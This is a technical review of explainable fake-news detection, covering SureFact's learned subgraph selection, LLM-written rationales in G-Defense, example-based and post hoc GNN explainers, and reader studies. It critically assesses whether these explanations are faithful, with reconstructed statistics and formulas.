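The vector $o_v$ describes the node's position in the graph, and $z_v$ describes its content. The state $s_t$ combines the whole article, the subgraph so far and the newest nodes. The symbol $\oplus$ means joining vectors end to end.

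Nobody had labelled which subgraphs were important, so Yang and colleagues trained the selector by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries choices and is rewarded for good ones. The reward is given only after the last round and equals the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. Training compares this reward with that of a baseline, the set of subgraphs that the selector currently rates highest. If the reward is 0.8 for a sampled set and 0.6 for the baseline, training makes the sampled choices more likely, in proportion to the difference of 0.2.

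The reward does not depend on whether the selected posts are good evidence. A subgraph that leads to the correct label through a quirk of the data gets the same reward as one that contains a refutation.

Learning from this reward alone is hard because there are so many possible subgraphs and the selector chooses badly at first. Yang and colleagues therefore begin with pseudo-labels, subgraphs that a ranking method like FinerFact's rates as important. The selector learns to imitate these, and the classifier learns to detect fake news from them. The two are then trained jointly, and the classifier gradually receives fewer pseudo-labels and more of the selector's own subgraphs.

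### From subgraphs to a verdict

The classifier compares texts word by word. For every pair of text nodes $q$ and $v$, it computes the cosine similarity $l^{i,j}$ between word $i$ of $q$ and word $j$ of $v$. It then summarises these similarities with ten kernels, each of the form

$$\Psi_\tau = \log \sum_j \exp\left(-\frac{(l^{i,j} - \mu_\tau)^2}{2\sigma_\tau^2}\right).$$

A kernel is a soft count of the words in $v$ whose similarity to word $i$ is close to $\mu_\tau$. If $v$ has three words, with similarities of 1, 0.5 and 0.48, a kernel centred on 0.5 with a width of 0.1 gives a count of about 1.98 before the logarithm. A very narrow kernel centred on 1 counts only the exact match.

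These counts help to set the attention on each word, together with a description of the path between the two nodes. Yang and colleagues explain the path with the reply "I doubt it", which means nothing until one knows which post it answers. Further attention layers combine the words into nodes and the nodes into one vector per subgraph. SureFact then repeats the kernel comparison between subgraphs, treating each node as if it were a word. The verdict is

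$$P(y \mid g_{1\sim M}) = \sum_m P(y \mid g_m)\, P(g_m \mid g_{1\sim M}),$$

so every subgraph has a probability of "fake" and a weight, which the detector could show beside it. But the probability for one subgraph also depends on the others, because information has already passed between them. A subgraph with a score of 0.9 might score quite differently on its own.

### Accuracy in 2022 and since

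Yang and colleagues tested SureFact on 815 articles from PolitiFact and 7,612 from GossipCop. The accuracies are averages over five splits of the data.

| Detector | Input | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, a language model | Article text | 0.884 | 0.815 |
| BERTweet, a language model | Posts, with a majority vote | 0.878 | 0.848 |
| GCAN | Text and retweeters | 0.837 | 0.751 |
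| FinerFact | Article, posts and users by topic | 0.909 | 0.837 |
| SureFact | Selected subgraphs | 0.944 | 0.866 |

SureFact came first on both datasets, but on GossipCop it beat BERTweet, which used no graph, by less than two percentage points. GossipCop graphs also average only 47 nodes. A graph of that size could fit entirely within the 64-node limit, so the selected subgraph may leave little out. Selection matters more on PolitiFact, where graphs average 205 nodes.

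The ablation study on PolitiFact casts doubt on how much the learned selection contributes. Yang and colleagues removed seven components in turn, and only the version without pretraining on pseudo-labels performed worse than the strongest competitors. The version without joint training still beat them, although its selector was trained only to imitate the ranking heuristic. An account may therefore appear in a SureFact subgraph largely because it was prominent in the graph, and the paper doesn't report how much joint training changed the selection.

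Later papers report higher accuracy. *Enhancing Fake-News Detection with Node-Level Topological Features* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.955 on GossipCop for its baseline, a plain GNN, compared with 0.881 for SureFact. The comparison is rough because papers prepare the dataset differently, and GossipCop's mixed sources make high scores easier to reach.

### Six readers and 30 articles

For the user study, Yang and colleagues drew 15 fake and 15 real articles from PolitiFact and recruited six participants. Each participant saw one display per article, used it to decide within two minutes whether the article was fake, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

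There were three kinds of display: FinerFact's output, which was a list of 30 posts and 30 users from five topics; the full propagation graph; and five SureFact subgraphs of 12 nodes each. The last two kinds were drawn with the visualisation program Gephi.

Six people judging 30 articles make 180 judgements, or 60 per display if the displays were shared evenly. The paper reports rates rather than counts, but 81.67%, 76.67% and 73.33% match 49, 46 and 44 out of 60 exactly. The split of errors between fake and real stories can be calculated from the F1 scores. Readers using SureFact made 11 errors, so their F1 score of 0.8136 means they correctly identified 24 fakes, since 48/(48 + 11) = 0.8136. All counts in this table are reconstructed this way, but the accuracy and confidence figures come from the paper.

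| Display | Accuracy | Correct, of 60 | Fakes correct, of 30 | Real stories correct, of 30 | Articles on which both readers agreed, of 30 | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinerFact's lists | 73.3% | 44 | 24 | 20 | 20 | 2.65 |
| Full graph | 76.7% | 46 | 22 | 24 | 22 | 2.85 |
| SureFact's subgraphs | 81.7% | 49 | 24 | 25 | 25 | 3.07 |

SureFact leads the full graph by three judgements. A simple comparison of the two proportions gives z ≈ 0.7 and p ≈ 0.5, so a difference at least this large would occur about half the time if the displays were equally good. Comparing SureFact with FinerFact's lists gives z ≈ 1.1 and p ≈ 0.27.

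Yang and colleagues nevertheless mark SureFact's accuracy as a significant improvement, with p below 0.05 on a t-test. They don't say which observations the test compared. A paired test could be more sensitive, because the same 30 articles appeared in every display. But even in the most favourable case, where three articles account for the whole difference between SureFact and the full graph and readers did equally well on the other 27, a two-sided paired t-test by article gives p ≈ 0.08. A one-sided test would give p just below 0.05.

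Having only six readers adds to the uncertainty. One or two who happen to be good at spotting fakes can shift the result, and each reader's answers to different articles aren't fully independent.

The paper presents the result as evidence that the subgraphs give more insight for verifying news. I don't think 49 correct answers against 46 are enough to support that claim. The advantage may be real, but finding out would take a much larger study.

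In the reconstructed counts, readers of FinerFact's lists identified as many fakes as readers of SureFact's subgraphs, but they called ten of 30 real stories fake, compared with five of 30. One possible reason is that FinerFact's display, as Yang and colleagues describe it, contained only posts and users, while SureFact's could also include sentences from the article. Angry posts shown without the article might make a true story look dubious.

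The agreement figures imply that two people judged each article with each display. In every display, there were three articles that both of them got wrong. The displays differed in how often the two readers disagreed: on ten articles with FinerFact's lists, eight with the full graph and five with SureFact's subgraphs. (The paper's row of improvements has the gains in confidence and agreement the wrong way round. Its own figures give 7.7% for confidence and 13.6% for agreement.)

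### What the readers' guesses measure

The participants had to guess whether the story was true, so the study tests whether the subgraphs are useful evidence about the news, not whether they show what SureFact used. Someone who sees a reply that links to a refutation can answer correctly from the reply alone, even if it had no effect on the detector.

That is worth testing, but a faithful explanation can even lower the score. Suppose SureFact labels a true story as fake because several accounts in the subgraph often discuss fake news. If the display made this reason clear, it might persuade readers that the story was fake, and their answers would count as wrong. They would do better with a display that hid the detector's mistake by showing a few sensible replies.

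Such cases were probably rare here, because a detector with 94% accuracy would mislabel about two of 30 articles. A study of faithfulness would include many articles that the detector got wrong and ask readers to predict the detector's verdict, ideally also after a change to the graph. Even then, readers might guess the verdict correctly without learning how the detector reached it.

The comparison also lacked some useful controls. No readers saw a random connected subgraph of the same size, or the subgraphs that the ranking heuristic would have picked. Either could have shown whether SureFact's learned choice helped, or whether readers just find 60 nodes easier to take in than a whole network. PolitiFact graphs average 4,335 edges, which is a lot to examine in two minutes, yet readers of the full graph still got 46 of 60 right. It would also help to know how well people do from the article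 alone.

The readers also saw explanations from a different configuration of SureFact than the one tested for accuracy. The paper reports an accuracy of 0.944 with eight subgraphs of up to eight nodes each. In the reader study, Yang and colleagues used five subgraphs of 12 nodes to match FinerFact's five topics.

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues varied the number of nodes a detector could use, which they call cognitive load, although no people took part. SureFact was more accurate than FinerFact and two language models at every setting, and adding nodes did not always improve accuracy. This indicates that SureFact can classify well from a small input, but a small input can still be a misleading explanation.

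### Is the explanation faithful by construction?

Yang and colleagues say their method provides "a crystal type of explainability" because people can easily understand which parts of the data the model uses. The claim depends on the discarded posts having no direct influence on the classifier. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, call this property "certification of exclusion" and describe it as a unique advantage of models that select part of a text and predict from it.

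SureFact only partly has this property. A vector for the whole article helps set the attention between subgraphs. If a subgraph contains no claim, SureFact also compares its posts with the whole article to decide how much they count. Sentences that don't appear in any subgraph can therefore still affect the verdict. This effect could be large, since RoBERTa reached 0.884 on PolitiFact from the article text alone.

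Removing the article from the classifier's input would close that gap, but the selector's choice could still indirectly carry information about the posts it discarded.

In stories like the Essien rumour, the selector could detect a denial among the candidate posts and leave it out. It could instead select a post containing the word "football" when it finds a denial, and one containing "hospital" when it doesn't. Through joint training, the classifier could then learn that "football" means "fake". The explanation would show the reader a harmless post about football and omit the denial that led to the prediction.

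Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give this problem a precise definition in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. Let $x_v = a$ mean that a set of inputs $v$ has the values $a$, and let $E_v = 1$ mean that the selector chose exactly that set. An explanation is *encoding* if, for some selections that actually occur, the label still depends on $E_v$ when the values are known. In such a case,

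$$P(y \mid x_v = a,\ E_v = 1) \neq P(y \mid x_v = a).$$

The selector's choice of these inputs then carries information about the label that the inputs themselves don't contain. In one of Puli and colleagues' examples, an explanation highlights a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a cold is likely. Neither feature is related to the diagnosis, but anyone who knows the rule can infer the diagnosis from which one is highlighted. Theorists have proved that graph selectors can likewise convey a label by selecting irrelevant nodes.

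SureFact's training allows this. The selector is trained together with the classifier and is rewarded when the classifier predicts the right label, but no term in the reward requires the chosen posts to be relevant. High accuracy on new stories would not rule it out, since a selector that can recognise new fakes can also signal them to the classifier.

Other parts of the training discourage signalling. The classifier starts by learning from the pseudo-labels, which come from a ranking that does not use the news labels. It must therefore first learn to use subgraphs whose selection wasn't trained to reveal the answer. But this protection weakens as joint training goes on, because the share of pseudo-labels shrinks. Yang and colleagues did not test for signalling, so it remains unknown whether SureFact does it.

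Something like this does happen in other selection models. Liu and colleagues give an example, which they call "cherry-picked", of a beer review that the model correctly classifies as positive about the beer's appearance. Human annotators marked a phrase describing how the beer looks, but the model selected a full stop.

They also ran an experiment on reviews of beer aroma. They trained a selector to keep about 10% of the text, with no reward for accuracy, and then trained a predictor on these more or less random fragments. This predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training data by relying on trivial patterns. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little about the aroma. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so the result mostly demonstrates overfitting, but it also shows how easily a predictor can learn to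 use input that should be useless.

Liu and colleagues regard an explanation like the full stop as unfaithful to the data but faithful to the model, because the predictor did rely on it. That is right if "the model" means only the predictor. But a deployed fake news detector consists of both the selector and the predictor, and something in the input led the selector to its choice. An explanation that leaves this out is incomplete at best.

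One could check SureFact by training a new classifier on randomly selected subgraphs, then testing it on the subgraphs SureFact selects. Random selection reveals nothing about the label, so the classifier would have to rely on the content of the posts. If its accuracy dropped sharply, signalling would be a likely cause. The check resembles EVAL-X, an existing score that measures how well the values of the selected inputs alone predict the label. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score cannot be encoding. When explanations must be short, however, an encoding explanation can still score higher than a non-encoding one.

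### Learned selection after SureFact

Researchers continue to study which parts of a propagation graph to discard. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Filtering Enhanced Graph Transformer for Robust Fake News Detection*, still criticize GNN detectors for failing to filter out noise from irrelevant users and for being hard to interpret.

*Rumor Detection on Social Media with Reinforcement Learning-based Key Propagation Graph Generator* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduced KPG, a rumour detector that also selects nodes step by step through reinforcement learning. The reward for selecting a node is higher if the node raises the probability that a trained Bi-GCN gives to the correct label, both immediately and over the next few simulated selections. KPG reached an accuracy of 0.889 on Twitter16, compared with 0.857 for Bi-GCN in the same tests.

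KPG's selected graphs would make strange explanations because a moderator could find invented replies and connections among the grounds for a verdict. When fewer than five candidate nodes are available, KPG generates new replies. This may happen often on Weibo22, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built, where half the graphs have seven posts or fewer. If KPG selects a post without the post it answers, it also adds an edge connecting the selected post directly to the source post. The selected graph also covers only part of the input, because KPG's final verdict averages in the prediction of a language model that uses the text of the source post and comments, apparently from the full graph.

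*Rumor Detection with Diverse Counterfactual Evidence* instead builds a necessity requirement into training. Its detector, DCE-RD, looks for several different subgraphs whose removal changes the result. This requirement relates more directly to what the model used than a reward for accuracy does, but whether it holds on new rumours still needs checking.

*CausalMamba* (2025) also removes influential nodes, but to show that its model finds points where moderators could intervene. In its illustration, removing the three top-ranked nodes splits the graph of a detected rumour into disconnected pieces. The paper takes this as confirmation, but removing the best-connected nodes would break up most reply trees, whatever a detector had learned. The illustration also doesn't include the verdict after the removal.

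## Ratings of explanations given in words or by example

Readers shown a highlighted subgraph have to work out why those posts matter. Some detectors instead explain their verdicts in sentences, and one system shows similar past rumours. Researchers often have people or a language model rate such explanations, which measures how plausible they are. The words or examples may still be unrelated to the verdict, depending on where in the system they come from.

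### G-Defense: arguments for and against each sub-claim

*A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced a detector called G-Defense. The nodes in its graph are a news claim and the smaller claims it depends on, rather than users or replies, so the explanation is about the claim's logic and not how the claim spread.

The language model GPT-3.5 first splits the claim into at least two sub-claims. It adds an edge between two sub-claims when one bears on the other, and between every sub-claim and the main claim. For each sub-claim, the system then searches web reports about the story for the five most similar sentences. Wang and colleagues excluded fact-checks and anything published after them from the search. GPT-3.5 uses the retrieved sentences to write two short arguments, one for "true" and one for "false". A smaller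 language model, fine-tuned for the task, then predicts the label from the claim, the sub-claims, all the arguments and a description of the edges in words.

The design assumes that the wrong side is harder to argue well. Wang and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4 rate the arguments on a five-point scale. For true claims, LLaMA 3.1's arguments that the claim was true averaged 4.15 for informativeness and 4.33 for soundness, while its arguments that the claim was false averaged 3.57 on both.

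One of their examples is the true claim that a new species of amphibian was named *Dermophis donaldtrumpi* as an unflattering reference to the US president. The argument for "true" on the second sub-claim, about the motive, was that the company EnviroBuild had paid for the naming rights and chosen the name because of the president's position on climate change. The argument for "false" on the first sub-claim was only that no such species existed.

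After the detector assigns a label, GPT-3.5 receives the label and the graph. It is prompted to give a verdict on each sub-claim and a rationale for the overall label. The system then removes the arguments that contradict the sub-claim verdicts and shows the reader the rest.

| Text | Written | Input to the classifier? | Shown to the reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-claims and edges | Before the verdict | Yes | Yes |
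| Arguments that agree with the sub-claim verdicts | Before the verdict | Yes | Yes |
| Arguments that disagree with them | Before the verdict | Yes | No |
| Verdicts on the sub-claims | After the verdict | No | Yes |
| Summary | After the verdict | No | Yes |

The summary cannot report how the classifier reached its label, because GPT-3.5 is given only the classifier's input and output. Had the label been "false", GPT-3.5 would have been prompted to justify that instead. The classifier did not produce the sub-claim verdicts either, although they look like steps in its reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that these verdicts remain valuable even when the overall label is wrong. That seems optimistic, since GPT-3.5 writes them after being told the wrong label.

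The classifier did receive the arguments. But the reader sees only the argument for the winning side, even though the method depends on comparing both. Another claim is that Congress passed the 22nd Amendment to keep Franklin D. Roosevelt from being re-elected. GPT-3.5's argument for "true" on the sub-claim about this motive gave a different motive. Wang and colleagues think such slips can help the detector. If this one did, the display left out part of the reason for the verdict.

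Even an argument that readers can still see may have influenced the classifier through its tone. In an example about treating COVID-19 with aspirin, Wang and colleagues describe the argument for the wrong side as less confident. A classifier could learn to respond to words like "may", while the reader assumes that it used the facts. This would resemble the signalling that SureFact's training allows. One could test for it by rewriting both arguments in the same tone, or by deleting them one at a time, and checking whether the label changes.

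The ablation study shows that the arguments matter to the detector in general, but not which arguments decided a particular verdict. On RAWFC, a set of 2,012 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes labelled false, half true or true, replacing each pair of arguments with a single analysis lowered the F1 score from 65.7 to 55.9. Removing the edges lowered it only to 63.4, and scores for the full system varied by about 1.2 points between runs.

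### Who rated the explanations

Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the explanations from 1 to 5 on four criteria. These are the averages on RAWFC. L-Defense is the group's earlier system, which doesn't split claims, and CofCED is an older detector that copies sentences from the reports.

| Explanation from | Misleadingness (lower is better) | Informativeness | Soundness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
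| GPT-3.5, given the correct label | 1.52 | 4.46 | 4.73 | 4.72 |
| G-Defense | 1.87 | 4.60 | 4.72 | 4.70 |
| L-Defense with GPT-3.5 | 1.91 | 4.17 | 4.41 | 4.49 |
| GPT-3.5, given only the claim | 1.97 | 4.00 | 4.44 | 4.68 |
| CofCED | 2.74 | 2.89 | 1.93 | 2.46 |

The rater had also written most of the explanations. None of the four criteria concerns faithfulness. Misleadingness, for instance, is about whether the explanation fits the correct label, regardless of what the classifier did.

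Explanations can get high ratings when the verdict is wrong. On LIAR-RAW, a larger set of PolitiFact claims with six labels, G-Defense's recall averaged only about 32% across the labels, but its explanations scored 4.38 for soundness.

Wang and colleagues defend the ratings by pointing to a strong correlation between misleadingness and how far the predicted label was from the correct one. In their published averages, the correlation is 0.91 on RAWFC and 0.98 on LIAR-RAW for the five methods whose explanations came from a language model, but adding CofCED reduces it to 0.33 and 0.08. CofCED's labels were closer to the correct ones than those of GPT-3.5 working from the claim alone, yet GPT-3.5 rated CofCED's copied sentences as far more misleading. Wang and colleagues attribute this to incoherence, which means that the misleadingness rating partly measured style.

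Five English-speaking adults also rated explanations of 30 RAWFC claims, and they too preferred G-Defense to every method that had not been given the correct label. They agreed little on the scores, with a Krippendorff's α (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance) of 0.36 for misleadingness and between 0.10 and 0.13 for the other criteria. They agreed much better on how the methods ranked, with a Kendall's W (which runs from 0 to 1) between 0.64 and 0.79. Some of the agreement on rankings may just reflect a shared dislike of CofCED's fragments.

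The five annotators also judged whether the claims were true. They made fewer mistakes with explanations than without, and slightly fewer with G-Defense's explanations than with L-Defense's. But they seem to have judged the same 30 claims in all three conditions, so they may have remembered some of them. The study is also about as small as SureFact's.

### mu2X: scores for text, metadata and the local network

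*Exploring Content and Social Connections of Fake News* (Lourenço, Paes and Weyde, 2025) presents mu2X, which labels tweets in English, Spanish and Portuguese as fact or misinformation. It joins a language model's encoding of the text to counts of replies, quotes and retweets. A graph attention network then combines these vectors across the tweet's local network.

Two post hoc methods explain the classifier's output. GraphLIME fits a simpler model to the classifier's predictions around the tweet and picks the features that best account for them. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as the input changes from a neutral baseline to the actual text, and gives each word a score between −1 and 1.

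GraphLIME's scores are at least based on the classifier's output. The word scores are less closely tied to that output, because the paper's formula for them includes only the text and the language model that encodes it as a vector. The graph network later turns that vector into a verdict, so a word could matter a lot to the encoding and hardly at all to the verdict.

Lourenço and colleagues illustrate the explanations with two tweets. One falsely announced that Roche was about to launch a coronavirus vaccine, and GraphLIME picked out the tweet's numbers of retweets (26) and replies (42). The researchers then looked at the people who had retweeted or replied, found that they tended to have other tweets classified as misinformation, and concluded that users who retweet tend to spread misinformation. This may be true of the data, but a retweet count doesn't identify the users who retweeted,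 so that part of the explanation came from the researchers rather than from GraphLIME.

They left human assessment to future work and simulated users instead. They marked a random 30% of the features as untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing all of those features changed it. The simulated user saw only the explanation, and distrusted the prediction if removing the marked features listed there changed the output of a linear approximation. With text, metadata and network combined, the user's decisions reached an F1 score of 0.82 when the explanation listed one feature and 0.81 when it listed ten.

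This test is relevant to faithfulness because the correct answer comes from changing the classifier's input. But a score of about 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. If two thirds of the verdicts stayed the same after the removal, a user who ignored the explanations and trusted every verdict would score 0.80.

In another test, Lourenço and colleagues added random features, retrained the classifier and counted how many of these features appeared in the explanations. They treat a low count as good. However, a classifier can learn to rely on noise, and a faithful explanation should then include that noise.

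The classifier's accuracy may also be less impressive than it looks. Its F1 score was 0.974 with all the features and 0.949 with either text or graph features alone. The data come from MuMiN, and about nine in ten of the MuMiN claims in Martirano and Comito's test were false. If the tweets have a similar mix, a model that always answers "misinformation" would have an F1 score of about 0.947 on that class, and an explanation of its verdicts should list no features because it uses none.

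### Showing similar rumours from the past

Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Agnostic and Diverse Explanations for Streaming Rumour Graphs*, explain rumours by example instead of scoring nodes or words. When a detector flags a rumour, their system searches those flagged earlier and shows the reader a few similar ones. In their illustration, a user with 10,000 followers posts a link to a year-old article, and someone who became their friend a day earlier quickly retweets it. A reader who sees several past rumours like this can work out the pattern.

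One argument for explaining by example is that human perception shapes rumours, so fixed rules describe them badly. Lists of features miss the structure of a rumour's spread, and counterfactual explanations show what would change a verdict rather than what led to it. Real examples can also serve as case studies that convince decision makers.

The examples should resemble the new rumour $q$ but not one another. One of the paper's scores for a set of examples $S$ is

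$$\mu_C(S) = 2\sum_{s \in S} \text{sim}(s, q) - \lambda \sum_{s \in S} \sum_{s' \neq s} \text{sim}(s, s'),$$

where sim is the similarity of two graphs, between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for repetition. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and two identical past rumours each have a similarity of 0.625 to $q$. Together they score 2 × 1.25 − 2 = 0.5. Replacing one of them with a rumour that has a similarity of only 0.273 to $q$, and 0.467 to the remaining example, raises the score to about 0.86.

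This formula doesn't include the detector. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may have played no part in the prediction, and that the detector may not have applied the same reasoning to them. They consider this independence an advantage because the explanations remain usable when the detector is retrained. But two detectors that flagged the same rumour for different reasons would get the same examples from the same archive. If a detector flags a true story by mistake, the reader will see similar rumours that appear to confirm the mistake.

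Nguyen and colleagues evaluated the examples by giving them to a second classifier and measuring how well it detected rumours. Its F1 score rose with the number of examples and, on synthetic data, levelled off at about ten. The examples therefore contain useful information about rumours, which makes them true to the data at best. The paper also reports large gains in utility, but the system is built to maximise utility.

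No readers took part, so the claim that examples suit human judgement was not tested. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite earlier studies in which explanations by example or by highlighted words did little to help people judge claims but could lead them to rely on wrong advice from an AI system.

### What explanations do to readers' judgement

Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 208 crowdworkers, who each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. Participants saw an AI system's verdict and how certain the system was, and could open the two documents it had used. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the system's uncertainty.

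| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was correct | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Usefulness rating, out of 7 | 5.12 | 4.98 | 4.70 |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. The study was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small change in over-reliance. People with explanations checked significantly less of the evidence. They also rated the explanations of the verdict as more useful than the bare restatement that the control group saw, although their decisions were no better.

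Each explanation of a verdict began with a statement that it listed the evidence that had most influenced the system. A language model wrote the explanations and the researchers lightly edited them, but the procedure did not measure that influence. One participant reported that the explanations sometimes helped to "spot errors in the AI's logic", though the errors may have been only in the explanations.

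In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately readers judged claims. For each claim, GPT-4o wrote a "content" explanation based on the wording and a "social" explanation based on the speaker's job, party and past credibility. The social explanations used no likes, shares or propagation data, so they differ from what a graph-based detector would offer. Readers saw no separate AI verdict, but each explanation argued that the claim was true or misleading.

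In the first experiment, 213 people judged eight claims about COVID-19.

| Explanation shown | Accuracy | Usefulness rating, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | – |
| Content only | 73.1% | 4.39 |
| Social only | 70.6% | 4.55 |
| Both, in agreement | 85.1% | 5.74 |
| Both, in conflict | 60.6% | 4.84 |

Readers rated two conflicting explanations as more useful than a single one, but they were less accurate with two than with one, and not significantly more accurate than people given no explanation. This is a good reason not to treat usefulness ratings as evidence that an explanation helps.

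A second experiment, with 231 people, covered COVID-19 and politics. Accuracy was 69% to 78% when the explanations agreed and 22% to 35% when they conflicted. People without explanations scored 48% on COVID-19 and 56% on politics. Gong and colleagues left these control groups out of their statistical tests, but the lower scores with conflicting explanations suggest that such explanations can make people less accurate.

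A system can also produce agreement artificially. G-Defense removes arguments that conflict with its sub-claim verdicts and writes a summary to match the label, even when the label is wrong. In the first experiment by Gong and colleagues, explanations that agreed made readers feel most strongly that they understood how the AI system judged claims. Explanations made to agree could create the same impression even if the text had little to do with how the classifier reached its verdict.

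Professional fact-checkers may be harder to persuade. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed ten of them, from five continents, for *Show Me the Work* (2025), asking where in their work they need explanations and what these should contain. The paper describes fact-checkers as broadly sceptical of AI tools and cites earlier work suggesting that explanations could reduce this scepticism. The interviews did not test whether any explanation improved their decisions, and controlled trials with fact-checkers are hard to find. The experiments by Warren and colleagues and by Gong and colleagues used crowdworkers and interfaces built for research, not tools that newsrooms or platforms had deployed.

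## Benchmarks with a known answer: post hoc explainers on synthetic graphs

Readers and raters don't know what the detector used, so they cannot check an explanation against it. Developers of post hoc explainers often avoid this problem by building synthetic graphs in which a certain pattern determines the label. They train a GNN on these graphs and measure how much of the pattern an explainer finds.

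Much of this work concerns the explainers GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX and PGM-Explainer. They work with many kinds of GNN, so one could apply them to a rumour detector such as Bi-GCN, but their developers did not test them on fake news.

### GNNExplainer and PGExplainer: weights on edges

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, introduced the earliest of the four. Given a trained model and one prediction $Y$, GNNExplainer looks for a small subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that is as informative as possible about the prediction:

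$$\max_{G_S} MI\big(Y, (G_S, X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S,\ X = X_S).$$

$MI$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and $H$ measures uncertainty. The first term is the same for every subgraph, so the task is to find a small subgraph that leaves as little uncertainty as possible about the model's prediction.

A thread with only 20 edges already has over a million possible sets of edges, so GNNExplainer doesn't try them all. It gives every edge an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 and solves

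$$\min_M\ -\log P_\Phi\big(Y = y \mid G = A \odot \text{sigmoid}(M),\ X\big).$$

Here $A$ records the edges, and $M$ holds adjustable numbers that the sigmoid function maps to weights between 0 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication, and $P_\Phi$ is the probability that the model assigns to its own predicted label $y$. GNNExplainer keeps the model fixed and repeatedly adjusts $M$ to raise this probability, with penalties for keeping many edges and for weights far from both 0 and 1. It then drops the edges with low weights. The objective rewards sufficiency, but it does not require the prediction to change when the explanation is removed.

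GNNExplainer can also learn a mask over features, which applies to all nodes alike. In Bi-GCN each feature is a word, so the mask would give a list of words for the whole thread without showing which reply contained them. In the main version of UPFD, the features are numbers from a language model, so a list of them would mean nothing to a reader.

GNNExplainer has to start afresh for every prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, introduced PGExplainer, which trains one small neural network to score the edges of many graphs. For a model that classifies whole graphs, the score of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ is

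$$\omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}([z_i; z_j]),$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the vectors that the trained GNN computes for the two nodes. During training, PGExplainer turns each score into a random edge weight,

$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \text{sigmoid}\Big(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\Big),$$

with $\epsilon$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1. A small $\tau$ pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, so that they resemble a real choice between keeping and dropping an edge. Training then adjusts the scoring network until the GNN makes the same predictions on the weighted graphs as on the originals. After that, PGExplainer can score a new graph without retraining, and Luo and colleagues measured speeds up to 108 times those of GNNExplainer.

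Edge scores can miss the effect of a reply's own text. In the toy thread from the first section, deleting reply A flips the verdict, but cutting the edge between S and A only lowers the mean from 2.5 to 1.25, which is still "fake". Reply A keeps its feature of 4 without the edge, and the pooling step still includes it. An explainer that only varies edges could therefore rate the connection to A as unnecessary, even though the verdict depends on A.

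### SubgraphX and PGM-Explainer: removing or altering nodes

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which scores groups of nodes. The method starts from the whole graph and removes nodes until a small connected subgraph remains. It repeats this many times using Monte Carlo tree search, which favours removals that have led to high scores but also tries ones it has rarely used.

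The score is a Shapley value. It treats the subgraph $G_i$ as one player in a game and every other nearby node as another player:

$$\phi(G_i) = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{G_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{G_i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

$P$ is the set of players, $S$ is any group of players without the subgraph, and $f$ is the model's output. The formula averages how much the subgraph adds to the output over all possible groups $S$.

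In the toy thread, the subgraph is the source post S and reply A. The other players are B and C, and each can be present or absent, which gives four cases. In the table, absent posts are deleted and an empty graph counts as zero.

| Other posts present | Mean without S and A | Mean with S and A | Difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1/3 |
| B | 0 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 1/6 |
| C | −1 | 3 | 4 | 1/6 |
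| B and C | −0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum is about 3.94. If we set the features of absent posts to zero instead of deleting the posts, the score is 3.

The number of cases doubles with each extra player, so Yuan and colleagues sample them. They also leave out nodes that are more steps away than the GNN has layers. That shortcut is a poor fit for Bi-GCN, because the model attaches the source post's features to every node, regardless of distance.

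Yuan and colleagues restrict SubgraphX to connected subgraphs because disconnected nodes are hard to understand. That reason concerns plausibility rather than faithfulness. If two decisive replies are in different branches of a reply tree, a connected subgraph that contains both must also contain every post on the path between them, whether or not those posts mattered. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) warns that SubgraphX cannot handle large graphs because its search tree grows exponentially.

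*PGM-Explainer* (Vu and Thai, 2020) changes node features but not the graph's structure. In each trial, it replaces the features of randomly chosen nodes with the average over all nodes, runs the model, and records whether the prediction changes significantly. After several hundred or several thousand trials, statistical tests select the nodes whose alteration tends to coincide with a changed prediction. PGM-Explainer then fits a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, to the selected nodes and the prediction. The diagram can show that one node matters only in combination with another, which a list of separate scores cannot.

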